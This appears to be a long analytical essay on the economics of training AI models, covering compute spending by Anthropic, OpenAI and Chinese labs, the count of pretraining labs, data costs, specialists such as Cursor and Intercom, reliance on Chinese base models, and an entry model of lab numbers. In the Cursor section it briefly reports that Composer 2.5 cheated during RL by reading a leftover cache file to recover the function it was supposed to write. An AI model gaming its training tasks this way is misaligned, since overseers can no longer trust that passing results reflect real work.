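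Before a lab commits thousands of chips for months, it tests its plans on smaller models, in what engineers call derisking runs. Epoch AI estimated that, excluding these tests, OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs for models it released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. That is a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. That 90% also includes any failed runs, since they produced nothing to release.

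That is one company in one year, and the two periods don't quite match. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown to compare research computing with companies' other expenses, each as a share of the total. MiniMax and Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu AI) are Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic column is less certain because it rests on press reports of the company's projections.

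| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research and training | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve customers | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
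| Staff | $2,900 million (30%), with other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | included above | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

Research computing was the largest expense at all three, although their budgets differ enormously. Z.ai spent $183 million on it, nearly 14 times the cost of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final run. Unless Z.ai's final runs were much larger than DeepSeek's, it too must have spent most of that money on something other than final runs.

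The figures for 2026 are much larger. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, made its accounts public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year. The net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of what models cost, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of convertible notes. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

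Computing cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in those six months. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. In the third quarter alone, computing cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, while staff cost $1.7 billion, much of it in shares. Anthropic's computing costs were $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which also estimates that OpenAI's are tripling each year.

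OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public by the press, show a similar dependence on computing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

A lab of this size also has to commit money years ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twenty years of spending at the third-quarter rate, so the company is clearly counting on much more growth. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion left. Its suppliers carry some of the risk, which they don't offer to do for small labs. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a company that buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal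 if Anthropic defaults.

### Anthropic's figure for its own models

Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much computing went into recent Claude models. Anthropic corrected one guess in 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", in a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had also used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same that day and added that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training runs, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

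The figure includes reinforcement learning (RL) and other later training, according to backslashN, citing McCandlish's replies. Their share of the total varies by lab. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2026 that later training used about 5% as much compute as pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen, and probably less for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. Anthropic relies more on RL, so its pretraining runs may be well below the stated limit.

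At the middle rate above, most of the year's Claude models cost less than $140 million each to train. Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill averaged $108 million a day. Ten training runs at the full 10²⁶ would have cost $1.4 billion, about a seventh of that quarter's bill.

A budget of $140 million is not necessarily enough to train a frontier model. The strongest models are probably the ones that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest, did, and that Opus 5.5 probably did as well. He also suspects that Opus 4.8 was trained partly on the output of a larger model. If so, a newcomer repeating the result would have to pay for the larger model first. The $140 million also covers only the successful training run.

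Still, the disclosure lowers outside estimates a good deal. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models started with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. He now guesses 16-bit arithmetic and the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. His FLOP estimate fell by more than his chip estimate because each 16-bit operation takes twice as much chip time. He also cut his estimate for the bigger model he expects Anthropic to start training in 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit to 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit. On H100s at $2 an hour, that lowers the estimated cost from about $4.2 billion to $2.1 billion.

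It also lowers estimates of how much text the models need. Nesov now guesses 60 tokens for each active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32 trillion tokens, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. If the guess is roughly right, a leading lab can train most of its products on no more text than an open-weight developer has already collected. A shortage that depends on ever larger runs would then be further off than the forecasts of training computation suggest.

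McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it has no access to their figures. The same limit may therefore not hold at OpenAI or Google. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, particularly two weeks after selling shares. But McCandlish was using the figure to argue for stricter rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed that regulation of large developers should start at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, a change he expects to affect his company more than most. Even the lower threshold, about $14 million of computing, would be slightly too high to cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

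### The falling cost of a given ability

The leading labs spend more on training each year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability is falling because researchers find ways to get the same result with fewer FLOP and newer chips do each FLOP more cheaply.

If training efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiments, and chip prices don't change, matching a $140 million run would cost about $39 million after two years. Their models were tiny, and efficiency may improve faster at the frontier. Nesov estimates that methods that became available in 2026 made each FLOP about three times as effective. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as he guesses, a lab that knew the new methods could make an equally good model with 10²⁶ FLOP, for $140 million instead of $420 million.

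The expensive part of frontier training is finding out which methods work. Epoch AI notes that if most spending goes on this, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute publish much of what they learn, which lowers the cost of entry for later developers. Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about their training methods, but staff move between companies, and just knowing that something is possible spares a rival some of the search.

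A developer that aims to stay a year or two behind the frontier can therefore enter the market for tens of millions of dollars. Leading does not get cheaper, because the methods that lower the cost of matching last year's model also let rivals build better models this year. Savings on final training runs also don't necessarily reduce total spending. Anthropic kept most of its runs under 10²⁶ FLOP in a year when its total computing bill grew about fourfold.

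Hardware prices may not keep falling smoothly either. Epoch AI reports that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63%, so a memory shortage can now raise the price of training even if processors improve.

### The labs that pretrain

The number of pretraining labs depends on the criteria used to count them. The table below includes organisations that, in 2025 or 2026, released a general language model of at least 30 billion parameters trained from scratch by the organisation itself. A technical report, company accounts or an outside estimate of the organisation's chips must also document work on that scale. These criteria exclude small models such as SmolLM3 and companies that only retrain another organisation's base model.

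| Country | Publish the weights of their main models | Closed, or publish only some | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allen Institute for AI, Arcee, NVIDIA, Reflection | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | 9 |
| China | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai | Alibaba | 5 |
| South Korea | Motif, Upstage | none | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under the United Kingdom, where it has its headquarters. The table puts it with its American owner.

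Sixteen is a minimum count. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Amazon, Microsoft, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also train their own models but disclose less about how they make their main ones. Including them brings the count to 23, and a full census would be higher because it would add national research projects and smaller Asian companies.

The five closed American labs have much more money to put into the next model than the Chinese labs do. Epoch AI tracks the chip use of the same five as leading frontier developers. It finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Yet four of the five Chinese labs in the table give their main models away, so a company looking for a free base model has more choice than one would expect from how the money is distributed.

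Companies have entered and left the field since 2023. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Arcee, Reflection and xAI started in 2023 or later, and some firms that began by building on other companies' models now pretrain their own. In 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs into Google DeepMind, and Databricks bought the model developer MosaicML. In 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI.

The best-known exits from pretraining came in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's founders, and Google hired Character.AI's founders. In China, 01.AI gave up training the largest models in early 2025. Lack of text probably didn't cause any of these exits, since open-weight developers were still enlarging their training sets at the time. It is much more likely that the companies had too little revenue to pay for computing. More developers have joined than left since then,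 so the record up to late 2026 shows no general retreat from pretraining.

### Data spending beside computing

Data is still a small part of a lab's whole budget. Willdepue's estimate for all the data suppliers in the industry is $7 billion a year, less than Anthropic alone spent on computing in the third quarter. Anthropic discussed spending $1 billion or so on RL environments over a year, which is about 6% of its computing bill at the early 2026 rate. The $1.5 billion book settlement equals two weeks of its computing at the third-quarter rate.

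The Chinese accounts allow a similar check for smaller labs, which might be expected to be more affected by the price of data. They do not list data separately. If purchases from outside suppliers fall under "other", they cannot have exceeded 15% of expenses at Z.ai or 27% at MiniMax, and that category also covers marketing, offices and everything else. Work on data by a lab's own staff would appear under salaries, so data's true share could be somewhat higher. Both companies still spent far more on research computing than on the whole "other" category.

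Google's licence with Reddit, OpenAI's with News Corp and Amazon's with *The New York Times* together cost at least $130 million a year, nearly as much as a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the middle rate. As it gets cheaper to train a model of a given ability, text would become the largest cost after research for a lab that had to buy such licences.

But a lab can pretrain on free collections instead, as Motif mostly did. A newcomer can skip the Reddit archive more easily than it can skip experiments, and it can reuse another lab's text but not its chips. For now, who can pretrain depends on the price of research computing, while the price of data mostly affects how well the finished model does particular kinds of work.

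Poorer labs are at the greatest disadvantage in RL. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend more on environments in a year than Z.ai would spend on everything at its early 2025 rate. Z.ai can still buy some of the same material, since SemiAnalysis believes Surge sells to both Z.ai and Moonshot, and Chinese investors are backing local suppliers that would charge less. A poorer lab can also avoid paying extra for exclusive tasks if it accepts that rivals will train on the same ones.

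## Companies that specialise other firms' base models

A company that starts from another firm's base model avoids the experiments that take up most of a pretraining lab's budget. Most RL specialists publish little about what they do next, but a few have named their base model and compared the resulting model with general models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Cursor's coding models

Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, has published the most detail. Its engineers compared possible bases on predicting Cursor's own code, programming knowledge and keeping track of a program's state, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). They chose Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot confirmed the choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced,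 and said Cursor was using the model under a commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks.

Cursor first continued the pretraining on a collection made up mostly of code. It then used RL on tasks like those its customers set, in simulated sessions with the same tools as the real product, and never trained on the same task twice. The reward depended mainly on the quality of the code, but Cursor subtracted a penalty for effort:

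**C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k × (1 − q))**

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 0.5, an effort of 3 carries a penalty of 2 points and an effort of 99 carries a penalty of 18. Because 33 times the effort brings only nine times the penalty, the model learns to finish easy jobs quickly without giving up on hard ones.

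The table gives Cursor's results, in per cent. SWE-bench Multilingual uses real problems from public software projects, and Terminal-Bench uses tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Cursor took the Terminal-Bench score for Opus from a public leaderboard and ran all the other tests itself.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
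| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over its base model on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, but only 9 and 14 on two public tests. Cursor built CursorBench from its engineers' working sessions. Its requests are vaguer than those in public tests, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code instead of 7 to 10, so CursorBench may well be closer to customers' work. But a company that designs both the model and the test can easily favour itself without meaning to. Even so, GPT-5.4 scored higher than Composer 2 on all three tests when Cursor published the results, and Composer 2's advantage was its lower price.

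Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same base model and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. For some of these tasks, one model deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Composer 2.5 sometimes cheated, in one case by working out the format of a leftover cache file and recovering the description of a function it was supposed to write.

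The best measurement of Composer 2.5 from outside Cursor comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company ranked the model third on its index of coding agents, second for cost per task and first on a test called SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA.

Specialising at this level takes a lot of compute. Cursor says that 85% of the compute budget for Composer 2.5 went to further training and RL, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot. At $2 per chip-hour, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $13.5 million, and further training in the same proportion would cost more than $75 million.

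### Customer service, law and finance

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers questions from companies' customers. About a week after Cursor released Composer 2, Intercom announced its own model, Fin Apex 1.0, which it had trained on records of past support conversations. Intercom told VentureBeat that Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help, compared with 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 71.1% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Intercom also said that Apex cost about a fifth as much to run as a frontier model.

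All these figures are Intercom's own, and the comparison left out Opus 4.6, which Cursor had already tested. Intercom refused to name the base model, saying only that it was open-weight and had hundreds of billions of parameters. It also did not say how much computing it used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the result comes from Intercom's training and how much from the base model.

A lead of two percentage points is worth only about $2 million a year to Fin, a product with nearly $100 million in annual revenue. Fin handles about two million conversations a week, so two points means 40,000 more resolved issues a week, at $0.99 each. Lower operating costs probably matter more. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that Intercom had been spending $3 million a year on summarising conversations alone, before it replaced GPT for that task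 with a fine-tuned Qwen model of 14 billion parameters.

Much of Fin's improvement also came before Apex. Fin resolved 23% of issues at launch, 51% "out of the box" after Intercom switched to Claude, according to Anthropic, and an average of 67% by the time of the Apex announcement. Most of that rise came from better general models and Intercom's work on the surrounding software.

In law, the best-documented case is a model from Applied Compute, a company that trains models for other businesses. The company used simulated workplaces from the data supplier Mercor, with documents, spreadsheets and tasks written by professionals. In a first run, described by Mercor (2026) in January, it started with Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6. Training on fewer than 1,000 tasks nearly doubled the model's score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work. Applied Compute then trained the newer GLM-4.7 on about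 2,000 tasks. Mercor reports that the resulting model came first in corporate law and fourth overall.

At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 a task, that training set would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Mercor had an interest in a good result, since it designed the test, scored the models and sells this kind of data. But it kept the test's tasks and workplaces out of the January training set. Neither company says what share of computation was spent after pretraining.

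The hedge fund Bridgewater had a different problem, as experts' time was too expensive to label every example. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how its team had non-experts label the examples, trained a model on those labels, and then ran the model on the same examples. Where the model's answer differed from the label, either the example was hard or the label was wrong, so the team sent only those cases to experts.

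The team then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on the corrected labels using RL. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* reports that ordinary GRPO improved the model greatly but left it short of the fund's 80% target, so the team changed the training method. The fund measured the results itself, on examples it had kept out of training.

### Why specialising can work

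Most business tasks are much narrower than what a frontier model can do. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, by chief executive Eoghan McCabe, argues that general models are more intelligent than customer service requires. A company that needs a model for one job can start from a smaller or older base and give up abilities its customers will never use. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* cites practitioners' examples of specialised models doing 10 to 30 percentage points better on well-defined tasks, and of a classifier with a few hundred million parameters matching a model about ten times its size. These reports come from people who build such models, so they probably leave out failures.

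Records of use are harder for a general lab to obtain. Intercom has billions of data points on what its agents and its customers' staff wrote and how each conversation ended, and very little of this was ever on the public web. But Intercom trains Fin only on records with identifying details removed, and it excludes data from customers who have health-privacy agreements, whose data it hosts in Europe or Australia, or who have opted out.

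Such records are most useful when they also show how well the model did. A programming company can run tests on the model's code, and a support company can check whether the customer's problem was solved. The second signal is weaker, because a customer who gives up in frustration may look the same in the records as one who is satisfied. According to VentureBeat, Intercom's reinforcement learning relies on actual outcomes and teaches its models to tell these cases apart. A law firm may not find out for years whether a contract was well drafted.

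Finally, a specialist can train a model in the product where people will use it. Cursor ran a copy of its production system during reinforcement learning so the model trained with the real search and editing tools. A general lab can do this for its own products but has less reason to do it for Cursor's.

Some of these advantages last longer than others. Tasks bought from a supplier are the easiest for rivals to copy, because the supplier can sell similar ones to anybody. Makers of foundation models are already Mercor's main customers. In September Mercor also published a training script and the weights of another model, so others can use its method. Intercom's support records are much better protected, as long as customers keep using Fin.

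### How a specialist can lose its lead

The next general model may outperform a specialised one at the specialist's own task, and Cursor's figures show how quickly this can happen. On CursorBench, GPT-5.2 scored 56.5%, GPT-5.3 Codex 59.1% and GPT-5.4 63.9%, although OpenAI had not trained any of them specifically for Cursor's product. Cursor's Composer 1.5 had scored 44.2%, so Cursor would have been about 20 points behind GPT-5.4 without the large improvement in Composer 2.

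Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, from scratch in 2023 with a large share of financial text, but bigger general models soon overtook it. Specialists can now avoid this more easily by starting from a strong open-weight model and replacing it when a better one appears. Intercom did this for Apex 2.0, which has a stronger base than Apex 1.0 and, by the company's account, resolves 8.6% more issues. In Intercom's tests, a related model for requests with several steps resolved 15% more than Claude Sonnet 5, the best frontier model the company tested for that work, which suggests Intercom has kept its lead so far.

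A better base gives a specialist a better product, even if several suppliers offer one at a low price. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then the same RL. The versions with a lower loss before RL earned higher rewards afterwards. McCabe told VentureBeat that pretraining is "kind of a commodity now", but Cursor's result and his own company's need for a stronger base suggest otherwise. If pretraining keeps improving as fast as OpenAI's loss curve suggests, specialists will have to change bases more often to keep up.

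Labs also compete with the companies they supply. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, so a coding company that rents their models pays its rivals for every task. Gradient Flow lists this competition among the reasons companies stop renting models, along with price rises and the withdrawal of models they depend on. But it is difficult to stop completely. McCabe wrote that Intercom was still a heavy Anthropic customer, both within Fin and for its own programming.

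It is less clear whether skills learned in one field carry over to others. In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) tested Applied Compute's model on three other benchmarks. The model improved on all three, including by 5.7 points on a test of professional reasoning, so it probably had not just learned the format of one test. But all three benchmarks measure office work or the use of software tools, so they are weak evidence about more distant fields. Cursor's smaller gains on public coding tests suggest that much of what a model learns is specific to the product it practised in. That is good for a company with one product, but it gives a general lab a better chance to defend its position with models that customers can use for everything.

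### Dependence on Chinese base models

Every specialist above that names its base used a Chinese model. Cursor chose Kimi, Applied Compute chose GLM, and Bridgewater and Intercom's summarising team chose Qwen. This pattern is strong enough to matter for the supply of base models in the United States, although four companies that happened to publish details are not a fair sample. Developers can also build on NVIDIA's models, as Jupiter-N, the Welsh-language model, shows.

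In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported on American companies' use of these models. It found that they were widely used but hard to track, because a company can download a model, retrain it and rename it without saying where it came from. Intercom, for example, doesn't name its base model, so its customers can't tell whether a restriction on Chinese models would affect them. The committees examined Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash as well as Anysphere. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that Airbnb's customised Qwen models include an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

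A ban on using such models would hurt specialists much more than an end to new releases would. Under a ban, a company would have to replace models already in service, which the committee says can take months. It could keep its records, tasks and graders, but it would have to repeat the training on another base. For a company that trained as heavily as Cursor, that training makes up most of the computing cost.

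If Chinese labs merely stopped giving away new models, existing copies would keep working, and specialists could continue to improve them. Cursor raised its score on SWE-bench Multilingual from 73.7% with Composer 2 to 79.8% with Composer 2.5 without changing the base model. Ivanov estimates that about half of recent progress in open-weight models came without a lower pretraining loss, which also suggests that an old base would lose its value gradually. A specialist would still fall behind any rival with access to a newer base.

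Chinese labs have begun to charge some users instead of closing their models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 under a licence that requires companies offering to run or fine-tune it to sign a commercial agreement, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Companies that only download the model have no such contract to cancel, and the newsletter cites Kevin Xu and Graham Webster's argument that these contracts would make it easier for governments to act against American companies that do business with Chinese AI labs.

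The committee also notes reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. However, Interconnects reported that Xi Jinping had publicly committed to open source as a strategy, and that Alibaba planned to publish the weights of its next large Qwen model. Willison recorded that Tencent had released another open-weight model, Hy4 Preview, with 770 billion parameters. Chinese companies therefore seem unlikely to stop releasing free models soon, though the best models may come with more conditions.

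American alternatives are trying to catch up. The committee concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Reflection had announced Beam the month before to compete with GLM-5.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*), but Zhipu had already released GLM-5.3. Beam may still suit specialists well, because Reflection also published its recipes for later training (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Amazon has since released an open-weight model called Ergo (Lambert, December 2026, *Podcast #21*).

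Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Composer 2.5 was still in service in early November, but by then Cursor, unlike most specialists, had another source of base models.

### Application companies that pretrain

Some companies that once relied entirely on other firms' models now train their own from scratch, but most of these models are small and do not write text. Gradient Flow describes one by Datadog, which monitors other companies' computer systems. The model predicts measurements that change over time, and its largest version has 2.5 billion parameters. It worked better when Datadog left out all public data and used only its own. A design platform trained a model with between 513 million and 1.5 billion parameters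 on 900 terabytes of material to generate three-dimensional shapes. A payments company is pretraining a model on transactions.

These companies pretrain because no base model covers their kind of data. They don't need a large share of the world's text, and projects of this size need only a rented cluster and a strong team. We therefore can't infer much from them about whether an application company could afford to replace Kimi or GLM.

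Cursor is the one clear case of an application company moving into pretraining at the scale of the leading labs. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". A month later it said the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5. In June its chief executive, Michael Truell, described a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained on more than 100,000 chips and meant for general use as well as programming (智东西, *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”*, 2026, a Chinese news report). This was probably Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released in July as the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026).

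Truell's reason, as 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026) reports, was that scale is the only lasting protection from competitors at this stage. McCabe's view is almost the opposite, but their markets differ. Programmers give Cursor's models long, difficult jobs, where a stronger general model directly threatens Cursor. Most support requests are easier, and Intercom can gain more from knowing its customers' policies than from a larger base model.

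Cursor, one of the most successful RL specialists, did not manage to begin large-scale pretraining as an independent company, and did so only by joining SpaceX, which already did it. Cursor had annual revenue of about $2.6 billion when SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion in shares, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). That revenue comes to about $650 million a quarter, roughly a fifteenth of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. When the purchase closed in August, Cursor (2026) named access to SpaceX's chips as the main benefit.

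## How scarcity would change the number of pretraining labs

Fixed costs help explain why Cursor, which could specialise a base model on its own, joined SpaceX to pretrain one. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a general model into three parts: a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each new use, and a low cost for each answer. A lab with ten times as many customers can spread the same pretraining bill over ten times the sales (economies of scale). It can also sell one model for editing text, planning holidays and checking code, without pretraining again for each industry (economies of scope).

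Both favour a few large producers. Korinek and Vipra compare base models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. Base models lack one of the main causes of that outcome, because a person gains little when others use the same chatbot, whereas a social network is useless without friends on it. Habit keeps customers with the market leader, and their use generates training data, but Korinek and Vipra doubt that this data is the main source of better models.

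When they wrote, competing models were very close in quality. The top model on a public ranking had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth when a user compared them, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered running costs. This resembled Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price only covers the cost of producing one more unit.

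Korinek and Vipra warned that the number of developers "a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast", because frontier models were becoming so expensive, but the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it or costs would grow faster. So far the number of language model developers has risen, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The number offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Some of these developers may not be pretraining labs, since a company can build its model on somebody else's base model.

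### A simple model of entry

A textbook model shows how fixed costs limit the number of labs. Suppose *n* similar labs compete, and each earns the following amount a year before fixed costs:

**A / (n + 1)²**

This is the standard result when firms with equal running costs choose how much to sell and the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise. A measures the size of the market, and a lab with no rivals would earn A/4. Each newcomer takes some of the existing labs' customers and also pushes the price down. If every lab must pay a fixed cost F each year, labs will enter until the next one would lose money, which gives

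**n = √(A / F) − 1, rounded down**

The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate. They set A at $400 billion.

| Fixed cost per lab (F) | √(A / F) − 1 | Labs the market holds | Each lab's profit after paying F |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5.3 | 5 | $1.1 billion |
| $20 billion | 3.5 | 3 | $5 billion |
| $40 billion | 2.2 | 2 | $4.4 billion |

Scarce data would raise F, each lab's fixed cost. If F rose from $10 billion to $11 billion a year, the market could still support five labs. Adding the $8 billion that OpenAI reportedly planned to spend on experts and RL environments in 2030 would reduce that number to three, if the market stayed the same size.

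Scarcity probably won't change the number of pretraining labs, which depends only on the ratio of A to F. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year. If F grew at that rate and A doubled every year, a market with five labs would have room for three after four years. If A tripled every year instead, the market would have room for eight.

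Real spending already looks high by this standard. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 is about $40 billion at an annual rate, though part of that pays for serving customers. Five labs could each cover an F of $40 billion only if A were at least $1.44 trillion. Their investors must expect a much larger market, or some owners must be willing to lose money on models. Meta, for example, could afford to give away its Llama models because its revenue came from advertising.

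The formula also treats all labs as alike, but many aim to build cheaper models somewhat behind the frontier. A separate market for those models, with A at $40 billion and F at $200 million, would support 13 labs. This may be why many open-weight developers can survive alongside a few very large companies.

### When labs choose what to spend

Labs partly choose F. If customers move to whichever model is best, each lab has a reason to outspend the others on quality, and the others have to follow. Suppose the F needed to keep up is always one fortieth of A. The market then supports five labs whether A is $400 billion or $4 trillion, because F rises in proportion to A, so the labs get bigger but their number stays the same.

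Garicano and Saa-Requejo write that each lab has to put its profits into the next training run and "cannot stop and harvest". They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent what it earned from the scanner on staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur call the same pattern an upgrade treadmill and expect it to slow once expensive training runs stop producing much better models.

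Scarcity could therefore raise or lower the number of labs. If spending more still improves models, but each improvement costs more, labs will spend more on licences, experts and the computing needed to learn more from each page. This raises F, and the weaker labs drop out. If extra spending barely improves models, the leaders have little reason to keep outspending the others and followers can catch up cheaply, so a severe shortage might leave more labs in the market than a mild one.

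Leading labs can also influence entry through how much they share. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models one established developer and one possible rival. The established developer's secrecy affects whether the rival enters only when the cost of entry is intermediate. When entry is cheap, the rival enters even if the developer is secretive, and when entry is expensive, the rival stays out even if the developer is completely open. If scarce data raised the cost of entry far enough, a leading lab could be more open than it is today without drawing in a rival.

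The table applies the entry model to four possible outcomes. Its entries are inferences from the model and from the arguments that follow.

| What becomes scarce | Cost of keeping up (F) | Profit available to labs (A) | Leading pretraining labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive data | Rises | Holds up, because models differ | A few, each strong in different fields |
| Useful text for everybody, with no way round it | Falls | Falls, because models are alike | More can keep up, but fewer can make a profit |
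| Computing and research talent, because text no longer limits training | Keeps rising | Depends on growth | A few, with many followers |
| Tasks and private records | Changes little for pretraining | Moves towards applications | About as many as now |

### Exclusive data and diverging labs

The blogger willdepue makes the best-known case that data will separate the labs. MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data* identifies him as Will DePue, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI. He argues that computing is a commodity, because everyone buys the same chips, but that data is not. He thinks frontier models have felt so similar because their developers trained them on much the same internet, and he expects them to diverge as each lab collects material the others can't get. He already sees this in OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, which he attributes largely to the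 labs deliberately collecting text and tasks.

His argument draws on an observation by James Betker, another OpenAI engineer, that different models trained for long enough on the same dataset end up behaving alike. If so, a clever design won't stop rivals from imitating a lab's model, and the lab has to own different data. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, adds that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI combine several layers of data: user activity, the company's operating records, licensed collections, text copied from the web and text written by models. A newcomer might match one or two of these layers but would struggle to match them all.

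Exclusive data would raise F, but it would also weaken price competition. A hospital that needs the one model trained on a large medical archive can't easily threaten to switch. Each lab would keep more of its revenue, so the market might support more labs than it would if only F rose.

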